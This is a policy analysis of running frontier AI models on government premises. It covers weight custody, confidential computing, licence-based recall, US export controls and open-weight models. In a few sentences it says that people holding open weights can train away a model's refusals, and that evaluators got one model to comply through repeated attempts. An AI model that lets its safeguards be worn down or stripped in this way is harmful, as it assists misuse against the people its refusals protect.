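Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud on a customer's premises. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini for the air-gapped version in August 2025 and began a preview for the connected version. When Google first announced the plan, Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos in May 2025 shows that a developer may make an exception for a favoured customer.

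A government can run Gemini without a Stargate-sized data center. Cirrascale, an American cloud company that resells Google's model, offers it both connected and fully air-gapped. Its smallest installation is one server with eight AI chips, according to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an April 2026 VentureBeat article that another site reposted.

Customers may not get Google's best model this way. For the connected version, Google Cloud lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model from 2025.

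Microsoft's equivalent is the Sovereign Private Cloud. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) describes three parts that can run without any connection: Azure Local for computing, Microsoft 365 Local for email and documents, and Foundry Local for AI models. Microsoft released the first two worldwide in February 2026 but limited large AI models to "qualified customers". Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes Foundry Local as a preview that customers must ask to join. They can choose models from Microsoft's catalogue or add their own.

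Phillips does not name the large models. The catalogue entries reproduced by Aspire, a toolkit for software developers, include gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and a small Mistral model, both open-weight. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on Foundry Local, Microsoft has some control over the platform but none over the model, which the ministry could move to other software. Gemini's weights are secret, so a customer that loses Google's permission cannot run the model elsewhere unless someone extracts a copy of the weights.

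### Which governments use them

Singapore is the best-documented foreign government customer. In a Chinese-language announcement, Google quotes Loh Chee Kin, deputy chief executive of the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a security technology agency. Loh says the agency helped plan Google's air-gapped product and test its deployment, and looks forward to building AI agents with Gemini for national security work. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves Singapore's police and other security services, says Gemini on this system will let it combine its own data with the latest AI. Both agencies described plans, so their statements do not show that either was already running Gemini.

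Evidence from other countries mostly concerns clouds rather than models. The Malaysian and British systems that Meinhardt and colleagues mention are clouds, and a local company, DNeX, operates the Malaysian one in partnership with Google. Google also announced air-gapped clouds in 2025 for BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, and for NATO's communications agency. In Luxembourg, the head of the telecommunications company Proximus endorsed Microsoft's disconnected product, but his company would sell it. Several foreign governments have bought or helped to test disconnected clouds, and some may well now run Gemini on them, though the public record doesn't confirm it.

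### Installing, updating and retiring a model

Microsoft approves each customer before delivering its system. According to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), customers must show a "validated business need", a term Microsoft does not define. An approved customer then uses a connected computer to download more than 250 gigabytes of files and a manifest of less than one kilobyte that contains the licensing information. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* instructs the customer to put the files on a shared or portable drive for installation and to activate the system with the manifest. The AI software comes in an "expansion pack", which the customer installs from a store of files inside the isolated network, according to Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment*.

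Google's procedure is similar. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to carry the software in on a portable drive and compare its checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with the expected one. The check protects the customer against damaged or altered software but gives Google no control over how the software is used afterward.

Updates come in by the same route. Microsoft releases a monthly package for disconnected sites, and the customer decides when to import it. Directions on Microsoft notes that customers lose support if they fall more than six months behind the current version. That puts some pressure on a ministry to update, but it could still run a version with a known fault for months without losing support.

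Retiring a model on a disconnected system takes physical work. For its most sensitive customers, Cirrascale offers to replace the whole server. Dave Driggers, its chief executive, says that the old machine "will be unplugged, purged, all the data gone", and that a new one will arrive with the next version of the model. This avoids having to ask a ministry to delete files, but the ministry must still let Cirrascale's staff into the building.

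Once the model is running, the developer has lost most of the five powers, some more completely than others. It can't send a live command to stop or change the model. Monitoring may shrink to measuring how much the customer uses it. Microsoft sells older, smaller AI programs for speech, translation and document reading that also run offline and write usage records to a local disk. Microsoft's sample record gives a meter name and a quantity, so a company that received the records could tell how much a customer had used the software but not what for.

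The developer can limit who uses the model mainly by choosing the customer. Microsoft reviews applications for the offline speech and translation programs within ten business days and ties each one to an approved account. After delivery, the customer's administrators decide who can log in. The developer knows where the first copy is at delivery, but how long it continues to know depends on how well it has protected the weights.

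### How a developer could keep custody on someone else's machine

Keeping custody of weights on another party's hardware would take six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. The host can copy the encrypted file as often as it likes, but it can't run it.
2. The host starts a machine with confidential computing, a feature of some processors and AI chips that seals off part of the memory from everything else on the machine, including its administrators. The machine loads the developer's software into the sealed area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of exactly what it loaded.
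3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built into the chip. This process is called remote attestation. The signed statement includes a random number that the developer has just supplied, so the host cannot send an old statement again.
4. The developer's key server checks the statement. If the chip is genuine and the software is an approved version, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the sealed area can read.
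5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and starts answering questions. Staff at the site see the questions and answers but not the weights.
6. The developer sets an end date for the key. The approved software erases the key on that date unless a renewal has arrived.

Google already sells part of this. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, and only on Google-certified hardware configurations. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* adds that these machines and remote attestation protect the weights as well as users' prompts. The overview describes the hardware as the customer's own, but the other document calls it "Google-managed". The difference matters in a dispute because a company that manages the machines may have staff who can access them.

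NVIDIA makes a similar promise for on-premises Gemini on its Blackwell chips, where confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer's prompts from the developer and the model from the customer. If this works, monitoring is harder because the developer can't read the prompts. The developer could include misuse filters in the approved software, and attestation would confirm that the host hadn't removed them. A government customer might accept filters that block some answers but is unlikely to accept software that reports its officials' prompts to an American company.

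It is less clear how to handle the keys on a fully air-gapped site, because steps 3 and 4 require messages to travel in both directions. Someone could carry the messages on a drive, or the developer could install its own sealed key server at the site. A power cut wipes the decrypted weights and the key from the machine's memory, so without an on-site server, a hospital might have to wait for a courier before it could restart its model. But the server would hold the keys and give the host another machine to attack.

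The last step is the furthest from being a real product for frontier models. Microsoft uses expiring licences for its offline speech and translation programs, and a yearly term for disconnected Azure Local as a whole. No developer is publicly known to have put an expiring licence on the weights of a closed frontier model held by a foreign government. A 2024 RAND report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, discusses a further step, still only a proposal, in which an AI chip itself would need a current licence to work. This would affect every model on the chip, including open-weight ones, so a government seeking independence would have good reason to refuse such chips.

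### Thirty days of continuity means thirty days of delay

The licence for one of Microsoft's offline programs is a small key file that decrypts certain files in the program. Microsoft says the licence has an expiry date, after which it can no longer run the program. Customers pay for a calendar year at a time. Under Microsoft's licensing terms, a trial lasts one month and the customer can renew it twice.

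These licences can lapse without anyone deciding on a recall. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked Microsoft's support forum for help with a customer who was trying out Chinese speech recognition on an air-gapped system. The software had displayed a warning that the licence would expire in three days. A lapse during a trial is a nuisance, but it would cause an outage at an emergency service. The effect would be the same whether the developer had found a fault, Washington had forbidden the renewal, or somebody had forgotten to ask for one.

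Suppose each licence lasts T days and a site normally renews it every r days, with each renewal starting a new T-day period. A site that loses contact can then keep running for between T − r and T days. It has the full T days if it loses contact just after a renewal, and T − r days if it loses contact just before the next one is due.

A promise of continuity has to hold in the worst case. If the developer promises G days, T − r must be at least G, so the licence must last at least G + r days. For example, a host promised 30 days with daily renewal needs a licence of at least 31 days.

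If the developer finds a dangerous fault and stops renewing the 31-day licence, but the host refuses to switch the model off, the model keeps running for another 30 to 31 days. Renewing more often narrows that range but cannot make the recall faster than the 30 days that the developer promised.

| Continuity promised to the host | Renewal | Licence length | Time to recall the model from an unwilling host |
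|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every hour | 25 hours | 24 to 25 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 8 days | 7 to 8 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 31 days | 30 to 31 days |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 60 days | 30 to 60 days |
| None | Once a year, on the last day | 365 days | 0 to 365 days |

The yearly licence in the bottom row works badly for both sides. A host that is cut off in December may lose its model within days, while a developer that finds a fault in January may have to wait most of a year for the licence to expire. Microsoft's yearly plans work roughly like this if the customer renews at the last moment. This may be tolerable for speech recognition but would be a poor way to control a model that could help attack a power grid.

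The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so a ministry with a 31-day licence renewed daily would have kept Fable 5 throughout, with at least 12 days to spare. But the ministry could also have kept the vulnerable version running for a month, about 150 times as long as Anthropic took to shut down its hosted service after receiving the letter.

A special emergency signal doesn't solve this problem. An unwilling host would block it, leaving the site in the same position as one whose cable had been cut, and the developer has promised that the host can keep operating in that situation. The calculation doesn't apply to a willing host, which can switch the model off as soon as it sees the evidence. Much of the practical value of a disconnected recall plan therefore comes from getting that evidence quickly to someone at the site who can act on it.

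The two sides could reduce the conflict by licensing more than one model. A hospital might receive the newest model with 3 days of guaranteed continuity and an older, well-tested one with 90 days. With daily renewal, the developer could then recall the newest model in 3 to 4 days even if the hospital objected, and the hospital could still use the older one for three months. This arrangement requires extra hardware, and it fails if both models have the same fault. It is still a better starting point for a contract than a single continuity period for every model, because hosts usually need a service to continue rather than a particular version of a model.

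Licences could also force a host to update. Each of Microsoft's licence files unlocks particular encrypted files, so an old licence may fail to open a new version of the program. A frontier developer could do the reverse and issue new licences that open only the corrected version of its model. The host could refuse the patch, but its old model would stop when the current licence ran out, so a modification would take at most as long as a recall.

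Daily renewal is easy for a site with an occasional connection. On an air-gapped site, someone has to carry each renewal in, and if the developer wants fresh proof of what the machine is running, someone also has to carry a message out. Security officers may object more to the outgoing message, even a small one. If a courier comes once a week, promising the site that it will always have at least 30 days of operation left requires a 37-day licence, and a recall by withholding renewal takes 30 to 37 days.

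The software also has to check the date while it runs, not only when it starts, because a server may go months without a restart. The check requires a clock that the host can't turn back.

Microsoft's own terms show that a disconnected system can still depend on its supplier. Microsoft says an Azure Local system set up to run disconnected sends out only registration data, when the customer deploys or registers it or renews its licence, and that the customer controls this. That should reassure a ministry worried about spying, but it leaves open what stops working if Microsoft declines to renew the licence. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many European defence agencies may remain exposed to a "kill switch" because their systems are so closely tied to American cloud companies.

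By contrast, an ordinary open-weight model on local machines can run without a licence check. Microsoft gives the example of an offshore platform or a remote mine that loses its outside connection while the local model keeps answering questions about safety procedures. Any government would like a frontier model to work offline in the same way, but a developer that wants to be able to recall the model can allow this only for a limited time.

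### When the host owns the hardware

Everything above assumes that the sealed area stays sealed. Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from a cloud company's staff and from hackers who get into the software. Google Cloud, for example, offers attestation of both the processor and the AI chip in its own data centers, where Google controls physical access. When the hardware is on a government's premises, the government itself might want to break in. It also controls physical access, the power and the repair schedule, and it can work for months without interruption.

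In 2025, academic teams, including one from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that attackers with physical control of a machine could defeat the protections on Intel and AMD server processors and, in some cases, produce false attestations. False attestations are the more serious problem for a developer because they could lead the key server to send the key to an unsealed machine, and the developer's records would show nothing wrong. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

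Despite these results, confidential computing stops a curious administrator, a thief with a stolen disk and probably a ministry without specialist staff. The results also don't show that anyone has extracted Gemini from a customer's server. Guards, cameras and seals that show tampering would add protection, especially if the developer's own staff inspected them. But a developer that relies on confidential computing to hold off a wealthy state's technical agencies is using it for something the chip makers say it was not built to do.

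The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* are one way to describe this gap. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. At level 4, the developer can withstand routine operations by the leading state intelligence services, and at level 5, their highest-priority ones. RAND thought that level 5 would take years to reach and would need governments' help.

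Developers' later claims have been modest by this standard. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, adopted in May 2025, did not cover states that specifically target the company. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised the same year, uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous capabilities. Both companies wrote their policies mainly for their own systems. A server in a foreign defence ministry is harder to secure against that state, which already has the machine and doesn't have to get past the developer's guards.

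The same RAND report advised developers to gather all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Disconnected hosting instead spreads copies across sites, each with a room, staff and backups that the developer can't monitor. If each site has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking a usable copy, and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one leak from n sites over y years is 1 − 0.99^(n·y). For one site over three years, that is about 3 per cent. For 20 sites over the same period, it is about 45 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and a careful host might be much safer, but a developer that judged each sale separately would miss how quickly the total risk grows.

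Short licences can help a little. When researchers publish a new weakness and the chip maker issues a fix, the developer can refuse to renew the licence of any machine that hasn't installed it. This works better with weekly renewals than with yearly ones. Short licences don't help against a flaw the host has found and kept secret.

### Why one extracted copy ends the possibility of recall

A decrypted copy of the weights can run without the developer's key, approved software or licence. The developer can change the keys at every other site, but this does not affect the decrypted copy.

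Once someone has extracted a copy of the weights, a recall works only on the hosts that kept to the agreement. The developer could let a hospital's licence expire and leave the hospital without a model, while the people with the extracted copy kept using it. If those people were the reason for the recall, the shutdown would do harm and achieve very little. The developer might not know that the weights had been copied, because the original would still be running and producing valid attestations.

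No one can prove that a model is gone either, since checking the known machines cannot rule out a hidden copy. Driggers says the data on a purged server is "guaranteed" to be gone, and he may well be right about that server. Attestation can add some evidence, such as a signed statement that the approved software erased its key at a certain time. But to prove that no other copy exists, the developer would have to show that the weights have never left the sealed area since delivery, and its evidence for that comes from hardware the host might have compromised.

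The host has a milder version of the same problem, because it can't easily prove that a sealed program has no hidden off-switch beyond the licence it agreed to, particularly if the developer won't let it inspect the code. The host and the developer could both follow the contract and still be unable to convince each other that they had.

This kind of distrust is manageable when the developer could tolerate losing control of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much safer to install in a foreign ministry than Google's newest model, because open-weight models of similar ability would probably be available by the time anyone extracted it. If a model's misuse could cause a catastrophe, the developer has to assume before delivery that it may never recover the copy.

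## United States rules on sending models abroad

A developer can refuse to send a model's weights abroad if it doubts it could recover them, and its government can forbid it to send them. In January 2025 the United States restricted the export of model weights for the first time. It abandoned the rule four months later, just before companies had to start complying, and soon began helping American companies sell complete AI systems overseas. The government now encourages exports but has not settled where the weights should be kept or who may switch a model off.

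### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The framework revised the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) existing export controls on advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). The framework listed these weights under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091.

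A closed model came under 4E091 only if its developer had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. BIS also included a test that could raise this threshold. If training a model as capable as the best published model required more than 10^26 operations, that higher number became the threshold. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, called the rule misguided in a public comment that he reposted in an online discussion of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

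This test exempted models no better than one anyone can download, which makes sense, but it also meant that American controls would loosen whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model, even a Chinese one.

Exporting controlled weights to any destination would have required a licence, as would transferring them between companies within a foreign country. The exceptions and the policy for granting licences divided the world into three groups. The table summarizes these groups, based on the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

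| Group | Advanced chips | Closed weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Largely unrestricted | No licence needed for companies based there, if the storage site met security conditions |
| Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Capped, with larger allowances for approved companies | Licences normally refused to local companies; companies from the first group could store weights there under the same security conditions |
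| China, other countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused to local companies; no exception for companies from the first group |

For weights, where a company was based mattered more than where its machines were. An American cloud company could have stored OpenAI's weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but BIS would normally have refused to let G42 hold them. In France, S3NS could apparently have received Gemini's weights without a licence, provided its site was secure enough. The framework therefore allowed the hardware to be abroad but kept custody of the weights with companies under the law of the United States or a close ally. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the first group and faced stricter rules than France.

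BIS also claimed authority over weights that had never been in the United States, if the model was above the threshold and had been trained in a data center that used controlled chips. A French company could have needed permission from the US government to give its own model to a Moroccan customer. The rule also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions, so a host state could not have escaped it by adapting a model to its own language.

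BIS told approved data-center companies that they could still offer hosted access, which lets customers query models over the internet. It said it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted this kind of access.

### The storage conditions

Anyone who stored controlled weights abroad without a licence had to meet security conditions. The site needed an annual outside audit against FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. It also needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response, and the server area could not have windows. The operator had to vet staff and exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

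The rules for the weights were stricter. The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to determine how much data each connection to those devices needed to send out, and limit it to that amount. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers.

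Transferring a one-terabyte model over six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 English words per second. A busy chat service could exceed that rate, but it would already have a narrow interface. The rule would mainly have affected maintenance and backup connections that let an engineer copy files freely.

Unusually for a cybersecurity standard, the rules required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", so officials had evidently considered that a host government might take the machines. They did not require the developer to be able to switch off a foreign copy, keep its decryption keys in the United States or delete the weights if BIS withdrew its approval. Approved data-center companies had to report twice a year how many chips they had installed, but not how many copies of a model they held. The main penalties were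 the loss of approved status, chips and future licences, which would deter a cloud company that wanted to keep growing but might not persuade a state that had already seized what it needed.

The framework was therefore better at preventing leaks than at preparing for a recall. It would have helped with recalls indirectly, because a developer can withdraw a model much more easily from a few trusted companies than from many governments.

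The Biden administration made its case in a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted the world's AI to run on American technology but considered it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology". The security standards were meant to let companies store weights "securely around the world" while keeping them from adversaries. The fact sheet also stressed that anyone remained free to publish weights. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to give its best model privately to a Brazilian ministry, but not to publish the same model's weights.

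### What survived the rescission

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS had originally given companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule and a full year for the storage conditions. The rule was therefore never tested in practice, so there is no evidence of how well the storage conditions would have worked.

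The administration had abandoned a regulation, but the export-control statute behind it remained in force, and BIS still told individual companies by letter that they needed a licence. Commerce sent such a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. That is right in practice, because nobody had enforced 4E091, the abandoned regulation's control on model weights.

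Allies might have preferred the older rule, although it was stricter on paper. It named the favoured countries in advance, did not restrict hosted access, and exempted permanent foreign employees of companies based in those countries. The June letter, by contrast, initially barred Anthropic's own foreign staff. Governments can also plan around a published rule, even one they dislike, which they cannot do with a letter to a foreign supplier.

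### The American AI Exports Program

The administration preferred to sell more AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to support exports of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Applicants must explain who will build, own and operate the data centers (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated aim is to spread American AI and reduce other countries' dependence on systems from American adversaries.

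Washington also became more relaxed about where companies train models. Under the framework, approved data-center companies would have needed permission to train models above its threshold outside the first group of countries. In May 2025 the administration signalled support for frontier training in the Gulf, as Chavez (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. If a developer trained a model there, the first copy of the weights would already be abroad. The administration also approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, although Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying them.

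The Commerce Department set out the terms of the export program in April 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Groups of companies apply with a standing package, and American officials promote the approved packages to foreign buyers. A package can also get faster licence reviews and referrals for government financing.

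The criteria for models mostly concern ownership. Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the entity that owns the model's intellectual property. An open-weight model can instead qualify if an American-controlled company deploys, adapts and supports it, unless the developer comes from a "country of concern" such as China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for a package for its own country, so a package for France could in principle include a closed model from Mistral.

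These criteria don't specify where the weights should be kept, who holds the keys or who may suspend service. Applicants must describe who will operate the package and what cloud services it uses, but they can propose a model hosted in Virginia or one that runs in a foreign ministry's own building. Commerce says that approval of a package "does not guarantee" an export licence. A government could therefore choose a package that American officials had recommended, and other American officials could later refuse to license the next model for export.

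Chavez anticipated this problem in February, before the call came out. He argues that Washington is offering partners control over deployment, so they can decide how to configure an AI system and what rules govern its use. They still depend on the United States for chips, frontier models and often cloud services. The administration had not promised uninterrupted access, or any right to keep operating if American policy changed. Companies that commented on the program had brought up the risk of a government cut-off, probably because their foreign customers had asked about it. Commerce's April criteria did not require applicants to address that risk.

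The department then demonstrated the risk itself when Lutnick cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two models while it was inviting companies to export American models. Applications were open from 1 April to 30 June, and he lifted the last controls on the day they closed. Commerce still received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). That total shows interest among sellers, who had probably begun preparing their bids before the letter, but not whether foreign buyers had kept their confidence.

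### Government review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that seemed to rule out compulsory licensing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

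The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Commerce could still send the June letter because it relied on export law instead. The letter surprised people partly because a developer reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have concluded that the government had chosen a voluntary system.

The order does not cover exports or the location of weights. It could help with recall because officials might find a fault while the developer still has every copy, or nearly every copy. Thirty days of testing can't reveal everything, as the Fable 5 jailbreak illustrates. An early review would be most useful for models that developers plan to publish or install on disconnected systems, because those models are hard to fix later. Open-weight models were outside the voluntary framework in August, although unnamed sources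 said officials might add them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

### The home state as a customer

The American government does not accept the dependence that it offers other countries. On 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs these agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

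This requires control over both recall and modification. Taken literally, it would rule out both an ordinary hosted model and an expiring licence that only the developer can renew. But agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means", and a contract would be much weaker protection, because a company that promises not to switch off a model could still do so. A disconnected copy with its keys on site or an open-weight model on the agency's own machines would satisfy the literal reading.

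To back the demand, Trump's memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also directs them to buy from several suppliers. This protects them better against losing one model than a promise from any single company would.

A developer that found a dangerous fault would need the government's approval to disable the affected system. That could delay a recall, though less than it would in a foreign ministry. The NSA can test models itself, and American officials have no reason to suspect that Washington is using the fault as a pretext to cut them off. The memorandum did not protect the NSA analysts who reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 a week later, because it guards against companies and adversaries, and the order came from the Commerce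 Department.

The Pentagon had already fought Anthropic over a related question, whether the company could restrict how the military used its model. In late February, as Froman recounts in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which could have let the government effectively commandeer the model, or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation never before applied to an American company. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials objected both to Anthropic's power to restrict uses and to its power to stop the model because they did not want a company to have the last word on military operations. The United States has more legal power over Anthropic than any other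 state does, so if it felt this dependent on the company, weaker states have more reason to worry.

A French or Singaporean ministry could copy the memorandum's sentence almost word for word into its own contracts, but no American package is known to offer those terms. The European Commission's proposed cloud rules would impose nearly the same requirement, and American officials who object to those rules will have to explain why only their own agencies need such protection.

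### Keeping weights home or spreading them

The best argument for restricting exports of weights is that each copy makes a model harder to recall. If a model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, the benefit of having kept it with the developer and a few allied cloud companies would far outweigh the lost sales.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export restrictions are self-defeating. They believe that three years of chip controls pushed Chinese laboratories to build cheaper, more independent technology, and that restrictions on models will push customers toward independence too. They point to the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised its Fugu Ultra model after the June order as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". This shows clever marketing, but the order is unlikely to have prompted Sakana to build the model, since that takes more than a few days.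 It is also hard to know how fast Chinese developers would have progressed without the controls. But their point about trust is persuasive, because the June order gave customers a concrete reason to doubt American suppliers.

Their argument is strongest against cutting off hosted access. A cutoff can end a government's service overnight, but it does not reduce the number of copies of the weights, because the government never had one. Restricting exports of the weights does reduce that number. The United States could keep its most dangerous models in secure sites and still let allied governments use them, roughly as the 2025 framework would have allowed.

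The case for promoting exports is also partly about recall. If American companies refuse to serve a country, it may download an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. An American developer could much more easily recall a model it hosts in that country's own data center. On this view, the export program could increase the share of the world's AI that someone can still switch off, even though it puts models in more places.

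That works only if developers keep control over the weights in these packages. If each of the 78 applications led to one foreign site with its own copy, and each site had a 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, the same illustrative rate as for disconnected systems, the chance of at least one leak within three years would be about 90 per cent. The real number of sites could be far lower, and many packages may never involve sending closed weights abroad. Still, Commerce's decisions about where the weights go could affect the risk more than its decisions about company ownership.

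Promoting exports also gives Washington more leverage each time a new customer signs up. Unless the program limits when the United States can use that leverage, it may eventually create demand for copies of model weights that nobody can take back.

The framework set storage conditions but included no recall plan, and the export program's criteria do not require either. Commerce could fix much of this without a new law, because it already considers a package's cybersecurity when deciding whether to approve it. It could ask every applicant where copies of the weights will be kept, who will hold the keys, how quickly the developer could withdraw a faulty version and what the customer would use in the meantime. Applicants can still change their designs before any customer has a working copy.

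## Open-weight models as a copy the state can keep

The Biden administration's abandoned export rule left developers free to publish their models' weights. Publication gives a government more control than any of the other arrangements. The government can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without a foreign key, licence check or operator, so nobody can recall it. By July 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, at least at hacking. Closed developers that refuse to allow local control may therefore lose some government customers to open-weight models.

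### What a publisher can still do

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model it has published can delete the files from its download page, ask other sites to do the same, and release a corrected version. But it can't delete or change the copies people have already downloaded, and it usually doesn't know who has them.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says open models provide "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate", which is close to what many governments want from sovereign AI. But AISI also warns that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

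Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it further on examples in which it complies. AISI didn't need to do this in its tests of recent open models, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and complied after a few repeated attempts.

A corrected version therefore helps only people who want the correction. A hospital would probably install it, while a criminal who benefits from the fault would keep the old one.

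### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 and offered them to governments through OpenAI for Countries, the programme behind Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) recommends the models for places where data can't leave the country and a third-party cloud isn't possible. The company also hopes they will give "swing states" a reason to build on "democratic AI" rather than autocratic AI.

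A country whose engineers learn to work with American open-weight models may well stay close to the United States. But Washington could not use those models as leverage in a dispute, because the country could keep running any it had already downloaded.

OpenAI released its most capable open-weight models but kept its frontier models closed. One of the released models, gpt-oss-20b, has only about 20 billion parameters. OpenAI can withdraw a partner state's access to its frontier models, so a state that wants a model it can keep has to accept a weaker one.

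The French developer Mistral publishes the weights of some models and, as a third option, sells licences for others that customers can install on their own premises. An on-site licence gives a ministry much of the independence of an open model, but Mistral knows who received the first copy and can bind the buyer by contract. Mistral still can't switch that copy off unless it has built in a lock.

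For the French government, Mistral has the further advantage of being a French company subject to French law, so no foreign commerce secretary could order it to cut off a French ministry. A Moroccan ministry that rented a hosted Mistral model would merely depend on France instead of the United States. An on-site copy would protect the ministry better, because the ministry could keep running the model during a dispute with either country.

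### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought open weights much closer to the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 completely until it published the weights, because until then people could use the model only through the company's own services.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each fragment of text. These 16 change from one fragment to the next, so the chips have to hold every expert in memory.

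The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. This is smaller than the parameter count suggests because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about four bits each instead of a full byte.

Running K3 is harder. Three of the eight-chip groups that S3NS rents out in France could hold it in memory, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips with fast links between them because the model runs more efficiently that way. That is a large purchase for a ministry, but far fewer than the 4,000 chips SAP planned for Delos in Germany. A state with open weights also still has to get the chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

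K3's licence also restricts cloud companies. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 only required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. According to Interconnected, K3's licence requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model as a cloud service. A ministry that runs K3 for its own staff isn't selling access, but a partner-operated cloud that offers K3 to several ministries probably is, and might need a contract with a Chinese company. If Moonshot later ended that contract, the cloud operator would still have a working model but would face a legal problem if it kept selling access.

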